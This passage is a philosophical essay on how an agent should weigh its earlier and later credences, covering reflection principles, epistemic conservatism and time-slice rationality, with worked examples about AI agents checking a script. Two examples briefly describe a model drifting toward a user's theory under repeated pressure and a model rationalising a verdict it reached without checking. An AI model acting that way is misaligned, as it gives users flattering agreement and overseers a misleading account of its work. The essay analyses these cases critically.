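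$$(1-r)\,P_{\text{now}}(A \text{ and } P_{\text{later}}(A)=r) - r\,P_{\text{now}}(\text{not-}A \text{ and } P_{\text{later}}(A)=r) = 0$$

Rearranging this gives the original principle, that the agent's credence in A should be *r* on the supposition that its later credence in A will be *r*. The LSQ case is therefore a counterexample to both versions, unless the drugged state doesn't count as an opinion.

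### When reflection holds, and what the losing bets reveal

Briggs adds two explicit conditions to the principle. Under Qualified Reflection, an agent should obey reflection if it is certain that it will conditionalize on whatever it learns and that whatever it thinks it has learned will be true. Given some idealisations, such as that the agent knows its own present credences, this follows from the laws of probability. LSQ violates one condition or the other, depending on how the drug works. The diner and the traveller to Shangri-La both fail the first condition, because they expect not to conditionalize.

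The qualified principle still has consequences that some people resist. In an example adapted from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if the scientist expects the later doubts to be a correct response to true evidence that isn't misleading, the scientist's confidence should fall now rather than when the contrary evidence arrives. This seems right. Similarly, a coding agent that knows most of its reported bugs disappear on retesting should write "possible bug" before the retest.

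An agent that violates reflection for a good reason can still lose money to the bookmaker's series of bets at the races. Briggs argues that such a loss can be a sign of either incoherence or mere self-doubt, and offers a test to tell them apart. The test is to hold the bets fixed and ask how they would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which the agent has different credences and would not have accepted them. The agent is incoherent if the bets lose in every situation, and merely doubts itself if they lose only in situations where its credences would lead it to accept them.

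If the bettor's credence tomorrow isn't 1/3, the bookmaker never buys back the main bet, and the three bets bought today lose money. They would have made money if that credence had been 1/3 and the horse had lost, so they reveal only the bettor's self-doubt.

A different agent breaks conditionalization. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the script contacts no outside server. If it learns that there was no contact, it will put the probability that the script is safe at 0.7, instead of the 0.9 that conditionalization requires. A bookmaker sells it a bet for 0.9 that pays 1 if the script is safe, with a refund if the script contacts a server. If the agent learns that there was no contact, the bookmaker buys the bet back for 0.7, and the agent loses 0.2. The bookmaker also sells it a side bet for 0.1 that pays 0.2 if there is no contact, so the agent loses 0.1 in total whether or not there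 is contact. All these bets are about the script and the server, not about what the agent will believe. As long as the agent can't be wrong about whether there was contact, it loses money in every possible situation.

The distinction is related to a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "it is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may be true, but nobody can sensibly believe it. In the same way, it may be true that an agent will reason badly, and the agent may have excellent evidence of this. An agent can also doubt its present judgment, and if it merely suspects that its credences don't add up, a bookmaker can exploit it too, with bets placed all at once. Briggs therefore keeps the betting argument for conditionalization and rejects the one for reflection. An agent that expects a drug to distort its judgment may have a reason to avoid the drug, but it has no reason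 to believe now what the drug would make it believe.

### How much should an agent discount a later credence?

Hardly any agent can be certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. For the rest, Briggs offers a corrected formula called Distorted Reflection:

$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r) = r - D_r$$

*D<sub>r</sub>* is how much too high the agent expects *r* to be. For each way it might arrive at *r*, the agent subtracts from *r* the credence it now thinks would be justified in that case. It then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of arriving that way, given that it arrives at *r*. *D<sub>r</sub>* is negative if the agent expects *r* to be too low.

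Suppose a user has a theory about what caused a fault, and a model has credence 0.3 that the theory is right. The model foresees that it may reach 0.8 by the end of the conversation. In past conversations of this kind, 60% of such rises came from pressure alone. The user just kept repeating the theory, which turned out to be true in 30% of those cases, so the pressure was no evidence for it. The other 40% of the rises came from good evidence, and the theory was true in 80% of those cases. The later credence is too high by 0.5 in the pressure cases and correct in the evidence cases:

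$$D_{0.8} = 0.6 \times (0.8 - 0.3) + 0.4 \times (0.8 - 0.8) = 0.3$$

Reaching 0.8 therefore supports a credence of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A direct calculation gives the same result, since the theory is true in 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5 of the cases in which the model reaches 0.8. If the model learned now only that it would later reach 0.8, it should raise its credence from 0.3 to 0.5. But in the LSQ case, nobody reaches 0.99 through good evidence. *D<sub>r</sub>* is then 0.99 minus the present credence, so learning about the later credence should not change the present one.

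The model should not move to 0.5 just because its credence might rise. Suppose it thinks it has a 20% chance of ending at 0.8, in which case it considers 0.5 warranted, and will otherwise end at 0.25, which it considers well calibrated. Its present credence of 0.3 is then correct, because 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3. Its expected later credence is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.36, and the extra 0.06 is predictable drift that comes entirely from pressure.

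Briggs points out that Distorted Reflection follows from the laws of probability and is useful for the same reason as Bayes's theorem: it breaks a quantity that is hard to judge into parts that are easier to estimate. The result is only as accurate as those estimates. Reaching 0.8 would support a credence of only 0.35 if pressure caused 90% of the rises instead of 60%, and 0.75 if it caused 10%.

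A discount of zero doesn't show that an agent reasons well, either. Suppose a model often ends at 0.6, half the time when the evidence supports 0.9 and half the time when it supports 0.3. The errors cancel, so *D<sub>r</sub>* is zero and reflection holds, although the model misjudged the evidence every time.

The 0.5 in the pressure example is the right credence only for an agent that knows it will reach 0.8 but not how. Once it reaches 0.8, it can usually tell from the transcript whether the user supplied a new log or just repeated the theory. An agent that always stays at 0.8 has an expected squared error of 0.34. Correcting every 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the error to 0.25. Going back to 0.3 after pressure and keeping 0.8 after good evidence reduces it to 0.19.

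### When the earlier judgment is the better one

Going back to 0.3 means deferring to an earlier judgment. Spohn, who builds on an idea of Michael Titelbaum's, proposes a backward-looking reflection principle for agents whose state has got worse. Supposing that its earlier credences were *Q*, such an agent should now adopt *Q*:

$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{earlier}} = Q) = Q(A)$$

The principle also applies when the agent no longer knows what its earlier credence was. If an agent has lost information and learned nothing, and it thinks its earlier credence was equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6, its credence should now be the average, 0.75. This is the martingale property in reverse. Spohn gives the example of someone who has forgotten the day of their dentist appointment. They can't coherently guess that it is next Wednesday while also thinking that yesterday they were quite sure it was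 Tuesday.

An agent should not defer to its earlier judgment on claims about its own present state. Spohn shows that without this limit, the earlier agent would have to know in advance exactly how confused it would become, which is absurd. The agent at step 3 may judge the script better than the agent at step 53 does, but not what the context contains at step 53.

An agent can't follow both principles about the same change. If the earlier state has credence 0.3 and the later state has 0.8, the forward principle tells the earlier state to adopt 0.8, and the backward principle tells the later state to adopt 0.3. Spohn proves that they are compatible only if nothing changes. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the earlier credences and *P*<sub>1</sub> the later ones, and suppose that the agent always knows its current credences. Then

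$$\begin{aligned}
P_1(A) &= P_0(A \mid \text{later} = P_1)\\
&= P_0(A \mid \text{later} = P_1,\ \text{earlier} = P_0)\\
&= P_1(A \mid \text{earlier} = P_0)\\
&= P_0(A)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the forward principle. The second adds only the earlier credences, which the agent already knows in its earlier state. The third applies the forward principle again, given those credences. The last is the backward principle. So the two credences must be equal.

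The agent therefore has to decide which state is better. Under Spohn's full reflection principle, an agent given the credences of another of its states should adopt the credences of whichever state is superior. This also covers the LSQ case, where the sober person should ignore the drugged one.

The full principle assumes that every change is for the better or for the worse. Spohn defends this by arguing that truth is the only standard for beliefs. A change that brings an agent no closer to the truth would therefore look arbitrary to it, and he counts an arbitrary change as one for the worse. He divides mixed changes into steps. For example, someone who learns of a Friday meeting with the president, and at the same time forgets having promised that hour to the vice-president, has changed once for the better and once for the worse.

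The remaining case, which Spohn calls the difficult one, is an agent that first loses information and then gains some. The agent at step 53 is in this position if it has lost the script and then read the bug report. Neither its earlier nor its later state is clearly better, and Spohn has no general account of the hypothetical state in which it has both documents. A person can only imagine that state, but an application can create it by starting a new run with both documents in the context.

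The pressure example is also mixed, because the model doesn't know which kind of change it will undergo. The full principle gives 0.8 if the rise comes from evidence and 0.3 if it comes from pressure. Weighting these by 40% and 60% gives 0.5, the same as Briggs's formula. Spohn grants that the formula may be correct but thinks it takes two steps at once, and would rather understand each step separately first. An agent that can't tell which step it will take has little choice but to average over both.

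The hardest problem is who decides which state is better. Spohn leaves this to the agent, so that the principle doesn't have to settle disputes about gut feelings or epiphanies, and he assumes that the agent's ranking of its states stays the same over time. But whatever distorts a credence may distort the ranking too. At 0.3, the model would rate a move to 0.8 through repetition alone as a change for the worse. An hour later, at 0.8, it may describe the same conversation as having helped it appreciate the user's arguments. The model then ranks whichever state it is in as the better one, so under the full principle it should keep its current credence both times.

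Ulysses, the hero of van Fraassen's title, solves this by having himself tied to the mast before he can hear the sirens, so that his earlier judgment prevails whatever he later thinks. This works because he knows that nothing in the song is a good reason to steer towards the rocks. A model that always favored its earlier state would also discard the 40% of rises that come from good evidence. It does better to look for signs that don't depend on how either state rates itself, such as a placeholder where a file used to be, or a transcript in which the user made the same claim nine times and never attached a log.

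## Does a judgment deserve extra weight because it is one's own?

Suppose a different model inspected the installation script at step 3 and left a note calling it safe. If that model has the same record as the agent, clearing 95% of safe scripts and 20% of harmful ones, its verdict also raises the agent's probability that the script is safe from 0.5 to about 0.83. The calculation doesn't depend on who made the inspection. Some philosophers think it should matter whose judgment it was, because a thinker has a reason to keep its own beliefs that doesn't apply to adopting someone else's.

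### Epistemic conservatism

Epistemic conservatism is the view that holding a belief gives one some justification for keeping it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Doxastic Conservatism*, Hamid Vahid distinguishes three versions.

- Roderick Chisholm held that merely believing something gives the belief some justification, provided nothing else one believes explicitly contradicts it.
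- Gilbert Harman, struck by how much of their evidence people forget, held that one may go on believing something until a special reason to stop comes up.
- Lawrence Sklar defended only a tie-breaker. If an agent blames a crash on the network and then learns that a full disk would explain it equally well, it may go on blaming the network.

Chisholm's version is the most controversial. Suppose someone flips a coin, doesn't see how it lands, and decides to believe that it landed tails. Chisholm's version implies that this belief has some justification, which seems absurd. A belief could also strengthen itself. Suppose the evidence alone warrants a credence of 0.8 that the script is safe, or odds of 4 to 1, and holding the belief counts as a further reason that doubles the odds. The agent then moves to 8 to 1, or about 0.89, without learning anything. Because the agent could have predicted this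 rise, its credences violate the martingale property.

In reply to the second problem, Kevin McCain argues that a new reason can be redundant and so add nothing to the reasons one already has. In reply to the first, Ted Poston argues that belief contributes only when one has no evidence either way. But then someone could reasonably think "the coin landed tails, but I have no evidence that it did", which is about as odd as Moore's sentence about the rain.

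Sklar's tie-breaker is more modest. But an agent that learns that a full disk would explain the crash equally well also learns that it may have misjudged the evidence the first time. This higher-order evidence should make it less sure that the network was the cause, and further rival explanations should lower its confidence again. McCain's own version of conservatism drops the protection for ties, so a belief loses its justification if the reasons on both sides are equally good and its opposite fits at least as well with the agent's other beliefs. Vahid objects that the justification then comes from evidence and fit, and I think this is right, because merely holding the belief adds little.

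### The belief-downloader

Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, starts from what makes conservatism attractive. People keep most of what they have learned in the form of beliefs. Christensen believes that India has more people than the United States but can't remember how he found out, so if he gave up the belief he would lose what he learned. But he also has reason to think he learned it reliably, since he went to school, reads newspapers, and hasn't been ridiculed for his geography. An expectant father who decides on a whim that the baby is a girl has no such reason, and already believing it doesn't seem to give him one.

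A conservative can answer that the father knows his belief is defective, and that conservatism covers only beliefs one has no reason to suspect. To test this answer, Christensen needs a case where it is reasonable to change a belief even though none of one's beliefs looks defective. He imagines that he is a keen amateur who studies fish and that he meets a professional ichthyologist at a party. He has a device that scans both their brains until it finds a claim about fish on which they disagree. It then replaces his belief with hers and switches itself off.

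He should clearly use the device. He doesn't know which belief it will replace, so he has no reason to suspect any particular one. He knows that he is fallible, but that can't count as a sign of defect, because then the conservative principle would never apply to anybody.

A conservative can still say that Christensen's own beliefs carry some extra weight, but that the ichthyologist's expertise outweighs it. Christensen therefore varies how much the other person knows. Suppose that whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If his own beliefs had extra weight, he should decline to use the device on someone who is right in half of these disagreements, and perhaps on someone who is right in 52% of them. Christensen thinks he should use it whenever the other person is better informed, however slightly, and decline when the other person is worse informed. If they are equally well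 informed, whether he uses it makes no difference, so his own beliefs carry no extra weight.

A replacement belief could clash with a person's other beliefs, so Christensen restricts the device to isolated facts, such as a memorized number of trout species. He admits he can't remove every clash, because a person who remembers having believed the opposite has some evidence against the new belief. Another worry is that causing oneself to have a false belief might be worse than leaving one in place. But if the device runs automatically unless stopped, someone who would let it run prefers not to interfere and has no preference for their old beliefs.

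The argument relies on an intuition about the tie that a determined conservative may not share. But in a tie, using the device is no more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. Any reason to decline would therefore have to come from something other than accuracy, and it is hard to see what that could be if the question is only what to believe.

Christensen concludes that rationality gives an opinion no special status for being one's own. He calls this the Principle of Epistemic Impartiality. The principle is compatible with sensible people keeping most of their beliefs, because they usually have no others to go on. Christensen calls this kind of stability an "artifact of access".

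Richard Foley argued that some partiality is unavoidable, since anyone settling a conflict between their present and future opinions must do so from their present point of view. Christensen replies that relying on a belief because one has nothing else is different from preferring it to an available alternative because it is one's own. An agent that can query another model for a few cents has alternatives more often than a person does, so it can less often defend relying on its own judgment by saying it has nothing else.

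### Time-slices and copied conversations

Treating one's own past judgments like anyone else's seems to ignore the importance of consistency over time. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in one day, without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, but a dozen physicists at a conference who each hold a different view don't. This suggests that people owe their past selves a kind of agreement that they don't owe their colleagues.

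Hedden thinks that this is the wrong explanation. The physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence stays the same all day. If the physicists all had the same evidence, they too ought to agree. His alternative treats the time-slice, an agent as it is at one moment, as the thing that is rational or irrational. It consists of two claims:

- Synchronicity: what an agent ought to believe at a time does not directly depend on what it believes at other times.
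- Impartiality: an agent's beliefs about its own attitudes at other times play the same role as its beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Earlier beliefs can still matter indirectly, for example because the agent remembers them. Hedden's main argument concerns a traveller called Pre, who enters a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her body, vaporises it, and builds two exact duplicates, Lefty and Righty, one in Los Angeles and the other in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, Righty, both or neither. But if Lefty learns something new, Lefty's evidence is enough to work out what Lefty should believe, without settling that dispute. Conditionalization, by contrast, ties Lefty's credences to Pre's only if they are the same person.

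This literally happens with language models. An application can send the same transcript in two requests and continue the two conversations separately. Both branches have the same weights and the same earlier text, including the verdict from step 3. It is not obvious which branch inspected the script, and neither needs an answer. If one branch reads a bug report, it should become less confident in the script, but the other has no reason to do so until it learns of the report.

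Suppose both branches then tell a third agent that the script is safe, and both rely on step 3. Their two reports amount to one verdict because they share the same basis. Hedden makes a similar point about human testimony: if Bob believes something only because Alice told him, hearing it from Bob adds little to hearing it from Alice.

Hedden still has to explain what is wrong with Frank without using a rule about change. He relies on Uniqueness, the claim that a given body of total evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational. If *P* is the one rational set of starting credences, and *E<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's total evidence at time *t*, then its credence in H at that time should be

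$$P_t(H) = P(H \mid E_t)$$

If the agent only gains evidence, following this rule at every moment changes its credences in the same way as conditionalization. The rule also covers an agent that loses evidence. Suppose the agent's credence was 0.95 right after it read the script, and at step 53 it has only the verdict and its own record to go on. Its credence should then be about 0.83. Conditionalization can't lower the credence, because the agent hasn't learned anything against the script.

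Uniqueness is a strong claim, because jurors who hear the same trial often disagree, and it seems harsh to call any of them irrational. Hedden answers that jurors bring different background information, so their total evidence differs. He adds that falling short of an ideal doesn't make anyone crazy.

He also replaces the reflection principle with a rule about experts. An expert is anyone who, as far as the agent can tell, has strictly more evidence than the agent and responds to it rationally. Conditional on an expert having credence *n* in a claim, the agent's credence in it should be *n*. The expert may be a colleague or the agent's later or earlier self. Like Spohn's full reflection principle, the rule does not determine the agent's credence once the agent has both lost the script and read the bug report.

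### What happens between one moment and the next

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, considers Impartiality well motivated but argues that Synchronicity, even if true, doesn't get rid of rational requirements over time. Zeno argued that an arrow never moves because at each instant it only occupies its own space, but he wrongly assumed that whatever happens must happen at an instant. Similarly, even if an agent's state at each moment settles what it should believe at that moment, some requirements may apply to reasoning, which takes time. A police officer's order not to move also applies over time, since nobody can violate it in a single instant.

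Podgorski compares two worlds to show that the moment-by-moment picture leaves something out. In the first, A gets some evidence, reasons from it and forms a belief. In the second, B1 starts the same reasoning, but halfway through, lightning makes her forget the evidence and stop. Elsewhere in that world, lightning puts B2's brain into exactly the state of someone halfway through the reasoning, and she goes on to form the belief. The first half of B1's history and the second half of B2's together contain every momentary state that A went through, but only A formed a belief in response to the evidence.

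A more ordinary version of this problem arises when people check a model's work. One model may go through a script line by line and conclude that it is safe, while another may decide at once that it is safe and then write an argument to match. Both could produce the same text, but it would still matter which one had checked the script.

Podgorski also describes a friend, Minnie, who habitually lies about whether she will come to parties but is too superstitious to break a promise made on the thirteenth of the month. On the thirteenth, she promises to come to his party. He begins to reason that she will come, and forgets the date at the very moment he forms the belief. On the time-slice view, he should already believe that she won't come. Podgorski thinks it was rational to form the belief that she will, because he could only respond to the evidence he had while he was reasoning. He allows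 that he may have to give the belief up afterwards. The example therefore shows why good reasoning can end in a belief that the remaining evidence doesn't support, but it doesn't show that a conclusion deserves lasting protection.

Requirements of this kind can handle copied travellers, because they apply to causal connections between mental states and not to personal identity. If Pre is halfway through an argument when she enters the machine, Lefty and Righty can each finish it, well or badly.

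Podgorski also doubts that Uniqueness explains what is wrong with Frank. If evidence consists of what one believes or knows, Frank's evidence may change whenever he changes his mind. If it consists only of present experience, there is too little of it to support most beliefs. This is less of a problem for a language model, because the text in its context doesn't change when it changes its mind. But the model's conclusions become part of that text. To avoid treating them as proof of themselves, one has to count as evidence only that the model wrote "the script is safe", not that the script is safe.

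In *Dynamic Conservatism* (2016), Podgorski defends part of conservatism by focusing on processes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes that one doesn't have to reconsider a question without a positive reason to, even if one's present evidence no longer makes the belief worth holding. An agent may therefore leave its verdict alone for fifty steps. But needing to run the script with administrator rights is a good reason to reconsider, and once the agent does, having believed the verdict for fifty steps doesn't count in the verdict's favour.

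### Throwing evidence away

Carr's more direct complaint, in *Don't Stop Believing*, is that time-slice views permit an agent to discard evidence. Suppose someone has strong opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime, and then learns of a study that counts against them. Without meaning to, he loses every belief about the study and stays as confident as before. At each moment, his beliefs may fit the evidence he then has. We can see what he did wrong only by comparing his beliefs at different times.

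Carr also describes someone whose set of beliefs changes at random every minute but is perfectly coherent each time. When asked where she comes from, she says Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. If all requirements of rationality are about single moments, she is ideally rational. Carr thinks she is obviously doing worse than someone whose beliefs are stable. On Carr's view, an agent's evidence is everything it has received, including what it has since forgotten, so her evidence changes much less than her beliefs do. This answers the possible objection that the two change together.

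Hedden discusses a similar case, in which a person's bias makes them forget whatever counts against a belief. He accepts that the forgetting is unfortunate, but thinks the belief can be rational once the bias is gone. He compares this bias to one that kept the person out of bookshops where they would have found the contrary evidence. But he does call it irrational to ignore evidence one still has.

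Carr's standard is more useful for a system that somebody designs. If an agent's summariser always drops failed tests, the agent may believe exactly what its context supports after each summary, but it is still badly built. Carr credits a similar comparison to Wolfgang Schwarz, in which someone who builds a robot to gather information in an unknown environment should obviously program it to change its beliefs only in response to new evidence. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz argues that an agent whose evidence gets worse should keep beliefs that its earlier evidence supported, partly because dropping them would foreseeably make it less accurate.

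Carr argues that forgetting falls short of ideal rationality even if nobody can help it, just as a person who can't stop believing contradictions is still not ideally rational. The requirements of rationality can be graded, so that some apply to agents who fail to meet others, like traffic laws that forbid speeding and also require speeders to pay the fine. An agent that can't keep its evidence still has to make its present beliefs cohere.

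Carr treats using the belief-downloader as trading some information for other information. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of landing heads. You see it land heads. A colleague learns whether it is fair, but not how it landed, and you can swap your credences for your colleague's. The table shows the squared errors, summed over the four combinations of coin and outcome.

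| You saw | Expected error if you keep your credences | Expected error if you swap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.48 | 0.275 |
| Tails | 0.44 | 0.71 |

You should swap after heads, if such trades are ever rational, but not after tails. A defender of strict conditionalization can reject such trades because they lose information. Carr leaves open both this response and a more liberal rule, on which ideal credences change only to maximise expected accuracy. Even the liberal rule is a requirement over time, so the downloader example doesn't refute all such requirements. But under the liberal rule, a credence still gets no extra weight for being one's own, and Carr and Christensen can agree on that.

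### When two parties have a reason to agree

A Dutch strategy seems to show that a person's earlier and later credences must fit together. Hedden compares it to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each gain by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Neither prisoner need be irrational, and Hedden thinks the same is true of the person's earlier and later stages.

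Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* discusses an earlier example of Christensen's that makes the comparison with other people explicit. A husband thinks rain is 25% likely, and his wife thinks it is 50% likely. A bookie offers the husband a bet that wins him $1 if it stays dry and loses him $3 if it rains. The wife gets a bet that wins her $2 if it rains and loses her $2 if it stays dry. Each bet is fair given the taker's own estimate, but together the couple loses $1 whatever the weather. Christensen concluded that since spouses may disagree about the weather, such losses don't show that a person's beliefs at different times must agree either.

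Easwaran and Stern think this depends on what the couple is doing. In the car park, their disagreement about the weather is harmless. Inside the shop, where they are buying one dinner, she may pick up strawberries and cheese for a picnic while he buys a roast to eat by the fire. Because they share a goal and can talk to each other, they ought to settle on a view of the weather good enough to shop by. Easwaran and Stern propose more generally that people, or stages of one person, have reason to make their credences cohere to the extent that they share a goal and can coordinate.

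People who disagree may want to be accurate as a group. If two colleagues have credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in a claim, their squared errors add up to 0.52 whether the claim is true or false. If both moved to 0.5, the total would be 0.50. Three researchers in one laboratory who want their joint picture of a molecule to be accurate therefore have a reason to compromise. Rival fossil hunters who care only about their own success don't have that reason, and neither do two mathematicians who can't communicate because of the Cold War.

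A person's earlier and later selves usually share goals and can coordinate through memory, but not always. After a religious conversion, someone may regard their former self as an opponent. An agent whose summary omits the verdict from step 3 is in much the same position as the mathematicians. The pressure to cohere varies in strength and can have several sources, since an agent may need to fit in with both its team and its own earlier work. Easwaran and Stern don't say how to settle conflicts between these pressures.

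### The same answer from another model

If the script's two inspectors have the same track record, Christensen's and Hedden's views imply a credence of 0.83 whichever inspector wrote the note. Chisholm's conservatism favours the agent's own belief, but this matters less than it seems to, because once the agent accepts the other model's verdict, that belief is also its own and gets the same extra weight.

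The difference shows when the verdicts conflict. Suppose one inspector called the script safe and the other called it harmful, and their errors are independent. A harmful verdict comes up for 5% of safe scripts and 80% of harmful ones, so the probability that the script is safe is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.20 \times 0.80} \approx 0.23$$

The probability that the script is safe is below one half because these inspectors rarely call a safe script harmful. It stays at 0.23 if the agent and the other model swap verdicts. If the agent gave its own verdict extra weight, its probability would be above 0.23 when that verdict was "safe" and below 0.23 when it was "harmful". Two agents with the same two notes would then disagree about the script only because each had written a different one. Harman's version needn't lead to this, since a contrary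 verdict from an equally good inspector is a special reason to reconsider.

Podgorski's view also gives the two verdicts equal weight as evidence. It allows the agent to use them differently, because the agent's own verdict may be a step in reasoning it hasn't finished, while it usually receives the other model's verdict as a report. But if a second model takes over the transcript with all the reasoning intact, it can continue that reasoning just as Lefty continues Pre's.

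On Carr's view, the agent's own case does differ from the other model's. The agent read the script at step 3 but never saw what the other model read, so ideally its credence would still reflect the script's contents. This is a reason to rely on the script rather than the verdict. If the agent misread the script, Carr's argument doesn't support keeping the mistake. If the agent can neither recover the script nor recall its contents, it has to rely on the verdict and its record, as it would with the other model's verdict.

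In Easwaran and Stern's proposal, whether two judgments are part of a joint task matters more than whether they have the same author. Two models that work on the same migration and share their notes have about as much reason to reach a common view as two stages of one agent. Two sessions in which the same model handles unrelated customers have very little reason to agree. But a reason to agree doesn't favor the earlier answer or one's own.

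In practice, all of these philosophers could accept the same policy for factual claims, such as whether the script is safe. The agent should keep the evidence where it can, note how it reached each verdict, and give its own verdicts the same weight as equally reliable ones from other sources. One can test whether a model weighs verdicts this way by showing it its own answer under another model's name.

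After a second look, an agent may have reason to give its own earlier judgment less weight than a stranger's, even if the two have equal track records, because repeated inspections by one model probably share blind spots.

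## What should an agent do when it has a conclusion but no longer its grounds?

People are usually in much the same position as the agent at step 53. As Harman stressed, they remember many conclusions without the evidence for them, and they don't seem unreasonable for it. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, gives the example of his own belief that there were three Punic Wars. He can tell only a rough story about them, which hardly supports the number three. But he is rightly more confident of that number than of rain later in the week, although he has just looked at the forecast.

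It can be reasonable to keep a belief after forgetting the grounds for it. Epistemic conservatives explain this by saying that holding a belief is itself a reason to keep it. The rival explanation is that the believer has reason to think they formed the belief reliably, which is how Christensen accounted for his belief about India's population. McGrath objects that this asks too much of young children, who remember many facts but can't yet think about how well their memory works. The objection has less force for an AI agent, because the agent or its developer can check how often its past conclusions were right.

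### Does a belief keep the standing it started with?

According to preservationism, a remembered belief is rational if and only if the person formed it rationally, unless they have since acquired some special reason for or against it. Its best-known defender, Tyler Burge, was concerned with long arguments. Someone who proves a lemma on page 1 and needs it on page 9 has to be able to use it without proving it again.

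In McGrath's counterexample to preservationism, a person believes that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because their six-year-old son said so. That was a bad reason, and the belief is false. Years later the person has forgotten where the belief came from and can't tell it apart from what they know about Rome and Carthage. Preservationism implies that they should give up this belief and keep the rest, which would be arbitrary from their point of view. McGrath concludes that it is now rational to keep the belief, although it was irrational to form it.

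The belief would lose its protection if the person still remembered the conversation with their son. McGrath holds that this happens when someone still has everything needed to see that a belief is badly founded and could see it with a little ordinary thought. One example is a gambler who believes that red is due and remembers inferring this from a run of black. So forgetting can make it reasonable to keep a badly founded belief, because it removes the only sign that the belief was badly founded.

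McGrath calls his view conservative, but he answers Christensen's charge of partiality by basing the view on a presumption that beliefs in general are well formed. A belief then deserves trust because it is a belief, not because it is one's own. This is close to the rival explanation and has the same limit. An agent that knows its notes are often wrong can't rely on the presumption.

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, defends a more historical view. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won baseball's World Series in 2005, but he was in Australia at the time and doesn't remember how he found out. He thinks the fact that they won has been part of his evidence since 2005. If his evidence were only that he seems to remember it, he might also need a reason to trust his memory, and he would have to rely on memory to get one. On that account, a mathematician who uses a remembered theorem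 in a proof would also be reasoning from a premise about their own psychology.

Weatherson suggests three conditions for a past belief to count as evidence now. The person must have known the fact and, since then, must not have received significant evidence against it or have reason to distrust their ability to preserve information. An agent that reads a compacted summary often fails the last condition, because it knows summarisers drop and invent things.

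An agent may also be unable to tell whether it meets the first condition. Weatherson imagines a double whose hacked browser showed the wrong winner in 2005 and who has since forgotten the web page. The double is just as sure of the result, and Weatherson admits he has no fully satisfactory account of what the double's evidence is. A theory of this kind can explain why one belief has better support than another, but it doesn't help an agent tell which of the two it has.

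### Schwarz's case for keeping the belief

The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that it would be odd to call you irrational for forgetting what you had for dinner last night. Schwarz agrees that limited creatures may do well to forget, but like Carr he thinks an ideally rational agent never would. When he argues against evidentialism, the view that beliefs should always fit one's present evidence, he mostly uses cases in which the evidence gets worse in some way other than ordinary forgetting. This is because someone who has forgotten their reasons for a belief may still have evidence for it. If they usually have good reasons for their beliefs about animals, the fact that they still believe something about frogs is some evidence that it is true.

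Suppose you build a machine that makes a perfect copy of your kitchen with you sitting in it. On Monday, before the machine runs, you are sure that you once went to school. By Saturday there is a copy of you that has all your apparent memories but has never been to school. If evidence depends only on how things seem to you, you and the copy have the same evidence, and that evidence doesn't favour your being one rather than the other. Evidentialism then implies that you should be only 50% confident that you ever went to school.

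Schwarz thinks you should stay sure. You knew on Monday that the copy would exist by Saturday, and this didn't make you doubt that you went to school, so you shouldn't start doubting it once the copy exists. Becoming unsure would also make you less accurate, as you could have predicted, and it would cost you money. On Monday a bookmaker sells you, for $0.90, a bet that pays $1 if you went to school. On Saturday you think the bet is worth $0.50, so you sell it back for $0.60 and lose $0.30.

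His last argument is that evidentialism would let people manipulate their own evidence. Suppose you find a lump in your neck that may be cancer. You could have someone make 100 copies of you, each with a harmless cyst. You should then be about 99% confident that you are one of the copies and that your lump is harmless, although nothing about the original lump has changed.

An evidentialist can reply that you have lost information, which naturally makes you less accurate and loses you money. Schwarz answers that you don't have to lose it, since you could keep your belief.

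A better reply for the evidentialist is to count the copy as well. The copy reasons as you do, so if you both stay sure that you went to school, your squared error is 0 and the copy's is 1. If you both move to 0.5, each error is 0.25, and the total falls from 1 to 0.5. The same reasoning applies to the bets. Suppose the bookmaker, instead of buying back your bet, offers both of you a bet that costs $0.40 and pays $1 to anyone who never went to school. You still lose $0.30 overall, but the copy gains $0.60. Schwarz grants that the bookmaker might not profit, and that his argument requires the copy not to count as you.

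The dispute therefore depends partly on whose accuracy matters. A person may reasonably care only about their own, but a developer who runs thousands of sessions wants all of them to be accurate, including those that inherit a record of a check that never happened. The evidentialist's rule is better for the developer's purpose.

Another reply, Weatherson's, is that your evidence depends on your history. You have genuine memories of school and the copy has only imitations, so your evidence still supports your belief. Schwarz tests this reply with a case in which a treasure is equally likely to be in a red, green or blue chest. You look into the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure in either, someone replaces that memory overnight with a memory of an empty chest. So on Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests, whatever you saw.

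Suppose only genuine memories count as evidence. If the treasure was in the red chest, your only genuine memory is of the empty green one, so your credence in blue should rise from 1/3 to 1/2. The same happens if it was in the green chest. If it was in the blue chest, both memories are genuine, so your credence should rise to almost 1. Your credence in blue goes up in every case, which violates the martingale property. A bookmaker could sell you a bet against blue for 2/3 on Sunday and buy it back for 1/2 on Wednesday.

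Schwarz recommends staying at 1/3 for each chest, as if you had learned nothing, because your state on Wednesday can't depend on what you saw. Likewise, if a summariser writes "no problems found" whatever the tests showed, the agent should have the same credence as it would without that summary.

### A note that reads "the library is safe"

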